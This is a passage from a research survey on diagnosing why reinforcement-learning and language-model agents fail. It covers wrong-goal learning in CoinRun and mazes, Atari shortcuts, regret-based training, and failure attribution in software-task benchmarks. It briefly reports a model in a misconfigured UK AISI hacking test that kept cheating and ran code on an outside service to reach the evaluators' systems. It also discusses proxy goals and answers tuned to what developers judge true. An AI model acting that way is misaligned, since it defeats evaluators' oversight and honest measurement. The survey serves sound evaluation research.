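They then trained new agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the wrong-goal failures, and doing it in more levels reduced them further. The network and training method could therefore produce agents that pursued the coin, but the original levels had not rewarded pursuing the coin over going to the right-hand end.

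Small variations help less. In a maze where the cheese was normally in the top-right corner, the researchers let it appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

### Coins collected by accident

The company Aligned AI repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023). It tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline agent that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%, so the standard agent's score doesn't show that it usually goes for the coin.

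The baseline agent ignores where the coin is. It succeeds because it only has to touch the coin, and a randomly placed coin often lies on its path from left to right. Many of these levels are like the maze with cheese in the only passage to the corner.

The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance if both agents played a similar number of levels, but it doesn't show that the trained agent sought the coin. An agent that has learned to avoid monsters and lava gets further, so it runs into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this plausibly explains the whole gap. In one run they show, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind it.

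A better baseline would have the trained agent's skills but be unable to see the coin. Langosco and colleagues came closer to this by estimating how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. Even agents trained with every coin at the end missed the coin less often than this baseline, which could mean they were weakly attracted to it. Because the baselines differ, the two papers' rates can't be compared directly. An evaluator could avoid most of this difficulty by placing coins where an agent heading right would never pass, such as behind the starting point.

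Armstrong's group also tested their own method, ACE, which uses unrewarded images from 50 levels with moved coins to produce two possible rewards. A person chooses between them by picking one of two images, and the agent then trains on the new levels with the chosen reward. This agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, 16.2 points above the baseline. A version that pursued the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, reached 65.42%, a gain of 9.9 points. Some of the improvement may come from practice on levels with moved coins, which the standard agent never had. ACE is proprietary, so outside researchers can't easily check this.

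### Separating further goals

Moving the coin distinguishes an agent that pursues the coin from one that runs to the end of the level, but the second agent might be either moving right or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet its value output, which estimates future reward, was highest just before the wall, so an evaluator who relied on that output would have expected the agent to stop there. A visible coin made no discernible difference to the value output.

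Another of their agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time (102 runs, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Colour apparently mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in their maze agents, although both groups used PPO and networks designed for images. Researchers therefore need to test each agent to find out which feature it follows.

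Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one kind of object, or first one kind and then another. They put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, running each of 276 pairs 100 times. From these results, they fitted a score for every object, separately for each agent. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairs held out from the fitting, compared with about half for guessing. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between two rewarded objects.

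Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent could still favour a shape that no longer brought any reward, so an evaluator who considered only the latest training task would miss a wrong goal that the agent was likely to have. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with the same algorithm and type of network, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of agent.

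### Easier games, lower scores

Moving a coin can also make a level harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) therefore tested agents mainly on easier versions of games the agents had already learned. Their tool, HackAtari, changes values in the game's memory during play and offers more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games.

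The clearest shortcut is in Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can read the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. In the altered game, the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent. DQN's score dropped from 19 to −15, where −21 is the worst possible. Changing the game exposed a shortcut that maps of which parts of the screen influence an agent had not revealed. Those maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

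The table compares DQN, IMPALA (an algorithm that collects experience in parallel, used here with a more complex network) and people without special gaming expertise.

| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing, player's colour changed | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
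| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, enemies removed | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

Most of these drops are not evidence of a wrong goal in Langosco's sense, although Delfosse and colleagues describe the agents as misaligned. The Pong agent may still be trying to return the ball but have lost the cue it used to find it. In Boxing, the agents seem to depend on the player's colour. PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 with the ordinary screen as input, but only from 97 to 96 with the objects' positions and types, without their colours, as input. In both games, the agents seem to lack skills that the original game never required.

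Kangaroo is the closest example of a wrong goal. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey, but she also gets points for punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues say that agents prioritize fighting enemies over the rescue. Without monkeys, the agents score almost nothing. But punches earned points in training, so the agents had learned to do what was rewarded, and the mismatch is between the reward and the game's story. A score near zero also doesn't show whether an agent could climb to the joey if it tried. To find out, the evaluator would have to watch where the agent goes, or train a copy that is rewarded only for the rescue.

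Human scores support the claim that the changes make the games easier. In a study of 15 games, they rose in 13, fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. The paper gives three different numbers of participants (128, 134 and 160), with at least eight per game in one account. Everyone played the original before the altered version, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Although people adapted better than the agents, they didn't necessarily play better, and in the altered Pong they scored only three points more than DQN.

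### Finding the revealing levels by their regret

In CoinRun, the researchers knew which levels to add to training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for a method that doesn't require knowing the proxy goal in advance. They first explained why an agent can learn the wrong goal from ordinary training, which aims for a high average reward, even when pursuing that goal does poorly on some training levels.

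Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the levels is distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses no reward on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If 1% of the levels are distinguishing, for example, the gap is at most 0.01. If training stops once the agent's average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, it may stop with this agent whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

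To fix this, they choose training levels by regret. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so a program that looks for high-regret levels will train it on more levels where the cheese is elsewhere. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its average reward on any mix of the possible levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The basic version of the proof assumes the agent can see the whole level.

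They tested this in three maze tasks. In two of them, agents with ordinary training learned the wrong goal when fewer than about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. In the task with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The best method calculated each level's highest possible reward exactly and made small edits to levels with high regret. It was robust in all three tasks, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000.

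Without an exact solver, the program has to estimate the highest possible reward in a level from the agent's best result there. This estimate was too low in a task where the mouse collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. The distinguishing levels have many keys and few chests, and an agent that wastes time on keys (much as Arghal and colleagues saw a language model do with a useless key) rarely achieves a high reward in them. The low estimate made the regret look small, and one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training as a result.

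The approach also needs a level generator that can produce distinguishing levels, and a reward that is correct in them. When training contained no distinguishing levels, regret-based training prevented the wrong goal only if the edits could create some. An evaluator could search for high-regret levels for a finished agent in the same way, then watch how the agent behaves in them to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill.

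Researchers can sometimes tell which goals to test by reading the policy itself, although large neural networks have no readable list of rules. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. The agent was supposed to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. Its tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava, and had no rule for getting around the lava. The researchers then tested for this fault by building levels with the goal and lava in varying places.

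### Goals nobody thought of

A test level can separate two goals only if they lead to different behavior in that level. The CoinRun agent that passed through the wall was not heading for the wall, but its goal might have been to move right or to move away from where it started. Both goals fit the 114 runs, and an evaluator would need a level where the agent starts on the right to tell them apart.

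Langosco and colleagues tried to formalize the distinction between goals and skills. They compare how probable a path is for an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it is for a simple device that reacts to what is in front of it. On scripted paths through a 20×20 grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a mostly random path. The researchers had listed every accessible square as a possible goal. They acknowledge that such a list is hard to make in complex environments and that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible.

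Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an observer could learn about an agent's reward by choosing the environments freely. In a single environment, many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward that is equal everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. But if the observer can set how every action moves the agent between a fixed set of states, a small number of experiments identifies any other reward, apart from its units and zero point. Those can't be identified because changing them doesn't affect behaviour. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 always lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

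This result requires the agent to act optimally in every environment the observer chooses. An agent trained on one kind of level rarely does, so a strange choice in a new level may be a mistake rather than evidence of its goal. Evaluators also can't build every environment, and Amin and Singh note that a restricted set may leave several rewards possible.

Some pairs of goals are especially hard to separate with a test. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an AI system trained to answer questions, including some about facts its developers can't observe. The system might learn to report what it believes, or to give answers the developers would judge to be true. Both goals lead to the same answers whenever the developers judge correctly. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can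 guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A test can separate the goals only if it includes a question that the developers would judge wrongly, and they usually don't know which questions those are.

Knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to predict what it will do in a new environment, because its behaviour also depends on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI whose goal is to choose whichever of two treatments has the best average result. In training, treatment A succeeds 40% of the time and treatment B 60%. The AI then meets patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by a second drug. One set of beliefs that fits all the training results gives A a 20% chance of success with these patients and B 80%. Another set that fits equally well gives A 80% and B 40%.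 An evaluator therefore can't tell from the training behaviour which treatment the AI will choose, and choosing A wouldn't show that it had stopped trying to cure patients.

Bellot and colleagues also derive a condition under which past behaviour does rule out some choices, assuming the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training. Ruling out a choice tends to be easier when the new situation was already common in training. In their example, patients with that blood pressure made up only 40% of training cases, too few to rule out either treatment.

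## Software and office tasks with a known solution: testing whether a failure recurs

Language-model agents do much of their work on tasks such as repairing a program or turning a spreadsheet into a report. Evaluators can build and alter environments for these tasks, but they can't calculate $V^*$ for every state of a computer's file system. Instead, they usually have a working solution and an automatic checker. Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, is typical. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task comes with a written instruction, a container (an isolated, reproducible computer set-up), tests that check the result, and a solution that demonstrates "a valid approach".

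### What a working solution shows

A working solution to the two-fork maze would be "left, then left". Running it proves that the treasure is reachable from the usual start. Since no policy can score more than 1, $V^*$ there is 1, the solution is optimal, and any agent that fails has scored less than it could have. But the solution gives no values for states off its path. Under $Q^*$, going right at fork A loses 1. An evaluator who has only the solution can tell that going right departs from it, but not whether that route also leads to the treasure.

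Realistic tasks can be solved in many ways besides the reference solution. Suppose an agent has to add up the sales in a file and save the total in a report. The reference solution uses a short script. The agent instead loads the data into a database, gets the right total and stops without saving it. The agent departed from the reference solution both by using a database and by not saving the total, but only the second departure caused the failure.

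In *GISAgentBench* (2026), a set of tasks with geographic data, agents carried out 68% to 83% of the required operations but solved only 12% to 33% of the tasks, so a run can be close to the reference solution and still fail. The two measures ranked the models almost identically, so closeness to the reference can still help compare agents. But differences from the reference are a poor guide to where an agent went wrong, because valid runs may order independent steps differently or use interchangeable operations. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) therefore uses a language-model judge instructed to look for defects such as a missing prerequisite, and not to count a deviation from the reference as an error in itself. When Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, its verdicts agreed with people's on 92.6% of 54 plans that were correct but differed from the reference.

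### From one failed run to new tests

*ProbeAgent*, released in November 2026, uses the reference solution to check the task and then tests explanations of failures on new tasks. It starts from a benchmark task that the agent has failed once. A language model builds a variant that changes the setting but keeps the question and the required outcome. The program then runs the variant twice without the agent. The reference solution must pass, and taking no action must fail. A separate model session also looks for mismatches between the instruction and the checker.

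If the agent fails the variant, a language model reads the record of the run and proposes an explanation with four parts: the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where the error occurs, the condition that triggers it, and the action that would correct it. In the sales example, the explanation is that the agent doesn't save its result after finishing the calculation, when the task requires a file, and that it should have written the file.

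The program then builds "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change other things, such as the subject, data, tools or output format. One sibling might ask the agent to query a database and deliver the answer as a JSON file. Each sibling must pass the same checks as the first variant. The same agent attempts it, normally three times, and a language model judges whether the same error recurs. A wrong total doesn't count as a recurrence, and neither does a failed attempt to save the file, even though that also leaves the file missing.

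The researchers ran this process on 22 agent configurations. Each configuration pairs a language model with a harness, the software that manages the model's context and decides when a run ends. The researchers collected 1,244 explained failures in 347 generated environments. One run can contain several failures. In the recurrence experiment, 119 of 239 proposed explanations reached sibling testing before the budget ran out.

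| Siblings tested | Siblings in which the error recurred | Verdict | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | At least two-thirds | Agent behaviour | 20 |
| At least 3 | Some, but fewer than two-thirds | Weak | 26 |
| At least 3 | None | Task-specific | 48 |
| Fewer than 3 | Any number | Unverified | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations tested on at least three siblings, 51% recurred in none of them and 21% met the criterion for agent behaviour. An engineer who changed an agent based on a single transcript would therefore often be fixing something the agent doesn't normally do.

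An error counts as recurring in a sibling if it appears in any of the agent's attempts, so the test can label an error "agent behaviour" even if the agent avoids it most of the time. Suppose an agent makes an error in 30% of its runs whenever the trigger is present, independently from run to run. The chance of seeing the error at least once in three attempts is $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$, and the chance of seeing it in at least two of three siblings is about 73%. If the agent makes the error in only 10% of runs, the test would label it "task-specific" about 39% of the time, even though the error isn't specific to one task.

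If a failure doesn't recur in a sibling task, the explanation may still have been correct about the original run. The agent may have struggled with something particular to that task, or the explanation may have named the right error but the wrong trigger. Because a sibling task changes several things at once, it can't show which change made the error disappear. Witty and colleagues could tell which change mattered in Amidar because they changed one variable at a time.

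Recurrence alone can't show that the trigger causes the failure, because every sibling contains the trigger. An agent that forgets to save in all of them may forget to save in every task. If the proposed trigger is a long calculation, the evaluator would also need matching tasks with a short calculation and the same request for a file. If the agent forgets to save the file just as often in those tasks, the long calculation isn't the cause.

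The collected failures show that a label such as "incomplete" can cover many different problems. *ProbeAgent* groups failures by their proposed causes, and in a set of 961 failures, the 264 labelled incomplete fell into 163 groups. Some agents planned a call and never made it, while others kept researching until the run ended and never created the file. But the groups average fewer than two failures each, and some probably describe the same fault in slightly different circumstances.

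### Language models as builders and judges

Running the reference and doing nothing turned out to be a weak test of a generated task. Over 1,451 build rounds, these execution checks rejected 349 candidates. The reviewing model then rejected another 638, or 58% of those that had passed. Its most common finding, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned the reward without the intended work. Neither run could have revealed such a shortcut, because the reference does the work properly and the other run does nothing. In 323 rounds the checker didn't test the requested outcome, and in 255 it imposed a requirement that the instruction didn't mention. (A round could have several findings.)

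The review missed some defects. When the researchers manually checked a random sample of 20 environments, six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format, including one with a wrong answer. For example, a checker might require fields in an exact order that the instruction never specified, so an agent that fails the task may have done nothing wrong. Because the sample is small, the true share of environments with one of these defects could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. In a classification of 940 failures, only 1.9% were attributed to formatting. That share may be low because agents usually happen to choose the expected format, or because the classification missed some cases.

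A single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, built the tasks, reviewed them, explained the failures and judged whether they recurred. The reviewer worked in a separate session and could not edit the tasks, so it could not fix a problem instead of reporting it. But if the model misread an instruction when building a task, it may have misread it the same way when reviewing it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under test, so it sometimes explained and judged its own failures.

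Two human annotators each looked at 30 failures, paired once with the description the program had assigned and once with a similar description from another group. They didn't know which was which. They accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and correctly rejected 83.3% of the alternatives, so the descriptions were usually accurate and fairly specific. With only 30 failures, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 73% to 98%.

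The annotators judged whether a description fitted what happened in a run, not whether the named trigger had caused it. The paper reports no human check of the recurrence verdicts, so the split between 48 task-specific explanations and 20 recurring ones depends on the model's judgement of what counts as the same error. A sample of sibling runs labelled by people would show how reliable that judgement is.

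### Looking for the decisive step in the record

Sibling tests need a working environment and many new runs. When an evaluator has only the record of a failed run, *AgentRx* offers a diagnosis that takes fewer resources. It looks for the critical failure, the earliest error from which the agent does not recover.

The program first converts the record into a standard format. A language model then writes checks based on the tool descriptions, any written policy, and the run so far. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* gives the example of a rule against deleting data without the user's confirmation. Other checks apply to only one run. When a shop assistant agent reported that 11 T-shirt options were available, the program wrote a check that recounted them from the tool's output. The program applies each check only at relevant steps and logs every violation with the evidence. Finally,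 a language-model judge reads the log and the run, and names the critical step and the type of failure.

To test this, the researchers annotated 170 failed runs by hand, which took 62.5 hours. The table shows the share of runs in which the judge picked exactly the annotated step, first without help and then with the violation log and a checklist of failure types.

| Source of runs | Runs | Median steps | Judge alone | With log and checklist |
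|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 39.3% |
| Cloud incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Two earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The log and checklist helped with customer service and the earlier collections but did little elsewhere. The 80% for cloud incidents is less impressive because half of those runs had three steps or fewer. On long runs, the judge still picked the wrong step more than half the time.

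A violation can also be real without being the original cause of the failure. In one run, an agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and made plans that relied on the missing file. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the run. The judge blamed the filter, although the earlier mistake had led to the block.

Success may still have been possible after the annotated step, although the paper uses the word "unrecoverable". Annotators can see that an agent didn't recover from an error, but not always whether it could have. Suppose an agent miscalculates the sales total at step 10 and submits the report at step 30. At step 20 it could still have rechecked the figure, so the task was not yet lost under an optimal policy. Identifying the step where $V^*$ reaches zero requires knowing what the best possible agent could still do, and a record of one failed run doesn't contain that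 information.

People also disagree about the decisive step. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 runs from Who&When, an earlier collection of annotated failures, and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In one such run, a coordinating agent told a web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated, so either could be blamed. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the certain cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so some apparent errors in diagnosis reflect disagreement about the answer.

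One way around this is to plant the error. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting a mistake. The evaluator knows the cause because they inserted it. Similarly, Pleiss and colleagues know the optimal policy because they generated the task from it. But a method that finds planted errors may do worse on mistakes an agent makes itself, which can build up over many steps.

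### Changing the run and continuing it

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished transcript isn't enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely happened in the same run. They cite an earlier study of failures in teams of agents, in which poor verification was also common in runs that succeeded. They want evaluators to restore the state partway through a run, change only the part of the history proposed as the cause, and let the agent continue.

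Ma's group use a similar method. Their program generates an explanation for a failure, edits the suspected instruction or plan, and re-runs the agents from that point. On two sets of web and file tasks, this turned 18% and 28% of the failed attempts into successes. The re-runs confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the explanations and left the rest undecided. Several different edits could each make the same run succeed, which is another reason to doubt that every failure has a single decisive step.

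A rescued run is not conclusive either. The new instruction may have given the agent help it didn't have before, and an agent that behaves partly at random may succeed on a second attempt even without the edit. One control is to continue from the same point several times without the edit and compare the success rates.

Restoring the state exactly is difficult because a snapshot can leave out something that affects later steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and continued each with a fixed script in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same snapshot behaved identically to one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the position of the random number generator that determines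 when a tool fails. Saving that position as well removed the differences. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the problem, and so would comparing only the final results, which were the same in every case.

### The path that successful runs share

Evaluators can also get a standard from many successful runs, without writing a reference solution or judging individual steps. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) did this with Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 language models each attempted 108 office and software tasks three times.

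For each task, Lee took the set of tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs. To avoid circularity, he left out runs by the same family of models as the one under study. A run's adherence is

$$\frac{|T \cap C|}{|T \cup C|},$$

where $T$ is the set of tools the run used and $C$ is the shared set. In one task, which involves recording information about software projects, $C$ consists of a tool for fetching data, one for writing a file and one for declaring the task done. A run that used all three and nothing else would score 1. A run that used only the first of them and one other tool would score 1/4.

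Lee compared runs of the same model on the same task, because comparing strong models with weak ones, or easy tasks with hard ones, would give little evidence of whether adherence matters. The comparison used the 515 model-task pairs (22.5%) in which the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. In the 488 pairs with enough data, adherence was 0.060 higher in successful runs (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). The difference is reliable on average but too small to diagnose a single run. Successful runs had higher adherence than failed ones in only 59.8% of the pairs.

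Lee interprets the difference as causal, meaning that straying from the shared path makes a run fail. This interpretation assumes that the randomness in each run is unrelated to its chance of success. As a check, he compared runs by their first move. Those that began with a less common tool succeeded 51.3% of the time, which is no evidence that an unusual start matters.

The assumption is strong because the same randomness that makes a model choose an unusual tool also determines everything else it writes in that run. If the model misreads a file, that mistake may make it fail and also lead it to try unusual tools because its plan isn't working. Adherence would then be lower in failed runs even if low adherence caused none of the failures. Lee acknowledges that something unobserved in a run could affect both adherence and success.

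Adherence in successful and failed runs was statistically indistinguishable up to the halfway point, and the gap was only 0.015 three-quarters of the way through. Lee takes this as evidence of gradual drift, in which each unusual call makes the next one more likely, but it fits equally well with an agent that gets into trouble and then starts trying other things. Some of the gap at the end may also come from how adherence is defined. In the software-project task, a failed run by the model GLM-4.6 never used one of the three shared tools because it didn't get as far as writing the file.

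A majority standard also works badly when a task has several good solutions. If half the successful runs search the web and half use a direct data connection, neither tool appears in a majority of runs. Lee notes that this weakens his measure. *AgentLens* (2026) instead merges successful runs into a branching diagram in which each complete path is one known solution. It treats equivalent actions, such as the same search with two different programs, as a single step. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a small network on a language model's internal activations during 100 successful runs, then flag the steps of a failed run that depart from the learned pattern. Their method found annotated errors better than prompting large models did and ran at least 200 times faster. However, an unusual step is not necessarily wrong, particularly if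 the agent has found a solution that none of the training runs used.

Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. The estimate comes from the fitted model and assumes that restarted runs would follow the shared path as closely as successful runs do. An ordinary fresh attempt has no such advantage, and the average success rate across the 515 mixed pairs was about 49%, so restarting alone might achieve only around half of the estimated gain. Lee proposes a direct experiment in which evaluators would copy a run at the three-quarter point, nudge one copy towards the shared tools and leave the other alone. If the nudged copies succeeded more often, that would be much better evidence that straying from the path causes failures.

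## The assumptions behind a diagnosis and how they are checked

When evaluators trace a failure, they compare the agent with a standard, such as an optimal policy, a working solution or the same agent's behaviour on a slightly different task. If the comparison is faulty, they can misidentify the cause even with a perfect record of the run. For example, the task may have been impossible, or the optimal policy may have had information that the agent lacked. Every diagnosis therefore depends on a few assumptions, most of which can be checked in practice.

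### The task is possible and the environment works

Suppose an agent has to buy a wireless mouse for under $30 on a computer-generated shopping website. It finds one listed at $24.99, but the product page gives the price as $34.99. It clicks "Add to cart" and the page changes, but the site's database records nothing. The task counts as complete when the database marks the order as placed, and no button on the site does that. Every policy therefore fails, so the agent's regret is zero, but an evaluator who sees only the failed run might conclude that the agent can't carry out a long plan.

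This website comes from *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Experienced evaluators can make the same kind of mistake. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, misconfigured a test of hacking skills so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and at one point ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. Its failure to solve the task doesn't show how good it is at hacking, although the cheating is worth knowing about.

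One check is to have a second program attempt every task. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, built a tool called AIProbe that does this. Differential testing is a method from software engineering, where engineers give two independent systems the same input and investigate if the outputs differ. AIProbe works in three steps:

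1. It varies the environment's settings, such as the size of a grid and the positions of obstacles, to generate 10,000 tasks per random seed.
2. A planner looks for any safe sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The planner can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's model of the world. It finds out what actions do by trying them in the simulator.
3. The agent attempts the tasks that the planner solved. If it fails one, AIProbe records an agent error. If the planner finds that no safe plan exists, AIProbe records an environment error.

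To see whether AIProbe detects known faults, the researchers tested an ordinary agent and three with planted defects. One lacked some information about its surroundings, one had trained with an incomplete reward, and one had both defects. The table shows averages over ten seeds.

| Environment | Solvable tasks | Impossible tasks | Errors, ordinary agent | Errors, missing information | Errors, incomplete reward | Errors, both defects |
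|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 | 125 | 96 |
| Cooperative navigation | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 | 3,373 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 | 776 | 675 |
| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 | 2,138 | 2,138 |

In Lava, the agent must cross a grid without stepping into lava. The ordinary agent failed 68% of its tasks, but none of these failures counted as agent errors because none of the failed tasks had a safe solution. Each of the defective agents failed 67% of the solvable tasks. Because their error counts are identical, the test can show that an agent is defective but can't distinguish one that doesn't see lava from one that has no reason to avoid it. Mehta and colleagues intended AIProbe only to separate agent errors from environment errors, as a first step before a finer diagnosis.

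Finding a plan proves that a task is possible, but running out of time doesn't prove that it is impossible. AIProbe's planner tries only a sample of action sequences, so it can miss one that works. In Flappy Bird, where a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, the planner timed out on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks, even with an hour and a half for each. In a separate comparison with a 30-minute limit, it labeled 817 Flappy Bird tasks impossible, while a breadth-first search, which tries every sequence in order of length, could confirm only 20. Mehta and colleagues say they confirm impossible tasks with a breadth-first search, but it is unclear how that search could have confirmed so many in Flappy Bird.

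AIProbe can't attribute a failure to the agent or the environment when the same actions may have different results. A simulated walking robot failed 7,880 of 10,000 tasks, but the researchers didn't attribute these failures to either because the robot's physics engine isn't fully deterministic. The paper's totals are also inconsistent in places. The ordinary collision-avoidance agent has about 54 failures in one comparison and 483 in another, so the paper's error counts are only a rough guide.

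A website's pages have to agree with the database behind them, so checking the site takes more than finding a route through its pages. Zhang and colleagues had a language model generate 500 websites for purposes such as shopping, banking and healthcare, each with 15 to 30 pages. Before any repairs, only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed within a step limit. A program then checked the links and database fields, four reviewers based on GPT-4 looked for subtler defects, and the system repaired what they found. This raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8% and cut the defects that blocked a task from 4.9 to 0.7 per site. Fixed rules alone raised the share only to 53.2%.

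The repair process used the same feasibility search that produced the 94.8% figure, so mistakes in that search could have inflated it. The researchers therefore wrote a second search program, which completed 92.9% of the 720 tasks they tried it on. They also replayed 240 tasks themselves, and 91.7% worked. In another check, the reviewing system found 87.2% of 1,286 defects that the researchers had labelled by hand, and 91.5% of its reports were correct.

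They also trained small agents on the websites and gave each failed run the first label that applied:

1. Environment invalidity, if no sequence of actions completes the task.
2. State-update violation, if the site rejected a change to its database or ended in an inconsistent state.
3. Reward mismatch, if the agent earned more than 80% of the available progress score but failed the final check.
4. Grounding error, if the agent chose the wrong button or field.
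5. Planning error, if it missed a required step.
6. Timeout or poor exploration, in all other cases.

Most failures on the unrepaired sites came from environment invalidity and state-update violations. Both were rare on the repaired sites, where most of the remaining failures were the agent's own planning and grounding errors. An engineer using the original failures to improve the agent would mostly have been trying to correct errors caused by the sites.

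The order of the labels affects these results. If an agent tries to check out with an empty cart, the site may reject the change, and the run then counts as a state-update violation even though the agent made the mistake. The agents tested before and after the repairs were also trained differently, so better sites may not explain the whole change in failures.

Small tasks with a computed optimum largely avoid this problem, because computing the optimum shows what an agent can achieve. Generated office and software tasks are much more likely to have it. Running a reference solution first, as *ProbeAgent* does, still lets some defective tasks through.

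### The reference has the same goal, horizon and information

An agent can take a reward of 1 immediately, which ends the episode, or walk for ten steps to a reward of 2. It takes the 1. Measured by total reward, this choice has a per-step loss of 1, and an evaluator might conclude that the agent can't plan ten steps ahead. But suppose that each step of delay reduced a reward by 10% during training. The distant reward was then worth only

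$$2 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.70,$$

so the agent chose correctly for the objective it had trained on. The evaluator can check this by recalculating $V^*$ and $Q^*$ with the training discount. If the loss disappears, the agent may plan perfectly well, and the engineer should change the objective.

The reference may also have information that the agent lacks. AIProbe's planner can walk into lava in the simulator, go back a step and try another way. Suppose two corridors look identical to the agent, and one of them, chosen at random, contains lava. The planner always finds the safe corridor, so AIProbe counts the task as solvable and would label every failure as an agent error, but even the best possible agent with the same view fails half the time. Mehta and colleagues deliberately treat missing information as a defect of the agent. That makes sense if an engineer can add a sensor, but more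 training with the same view wouldn't help. The oracle for hidden maps avoids this by using only what the agent has already seen.

A reference plan that only solves the task can't show how efficient the agent was. AIProbe's planner stops at the first safe plan it finds, which may be long. In one of the paper's examples, the planner tries sequences of 124 actions to reach a goal 40 squares away. An agent that needed 100 actions would look efficient compared with a plan of that length.

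If several actions are equally good but the evaluator accepts only one, it wrongly counts the others as errors. Scoring two optimal policies that break ties differently can catch this, since both should have a loss of zero. The Connect Four solver would fail this check for an agent whose only goal is to win, because the solver marks slower wins as errors.

A* in the fully visible maze meets this assumption, and so do the hidden policies of the generated environments within their training range. UCB and the working solutions in *ProbeAgent* do not, because neither is guaranteed to be optimal.

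### A change to the task alters only one property

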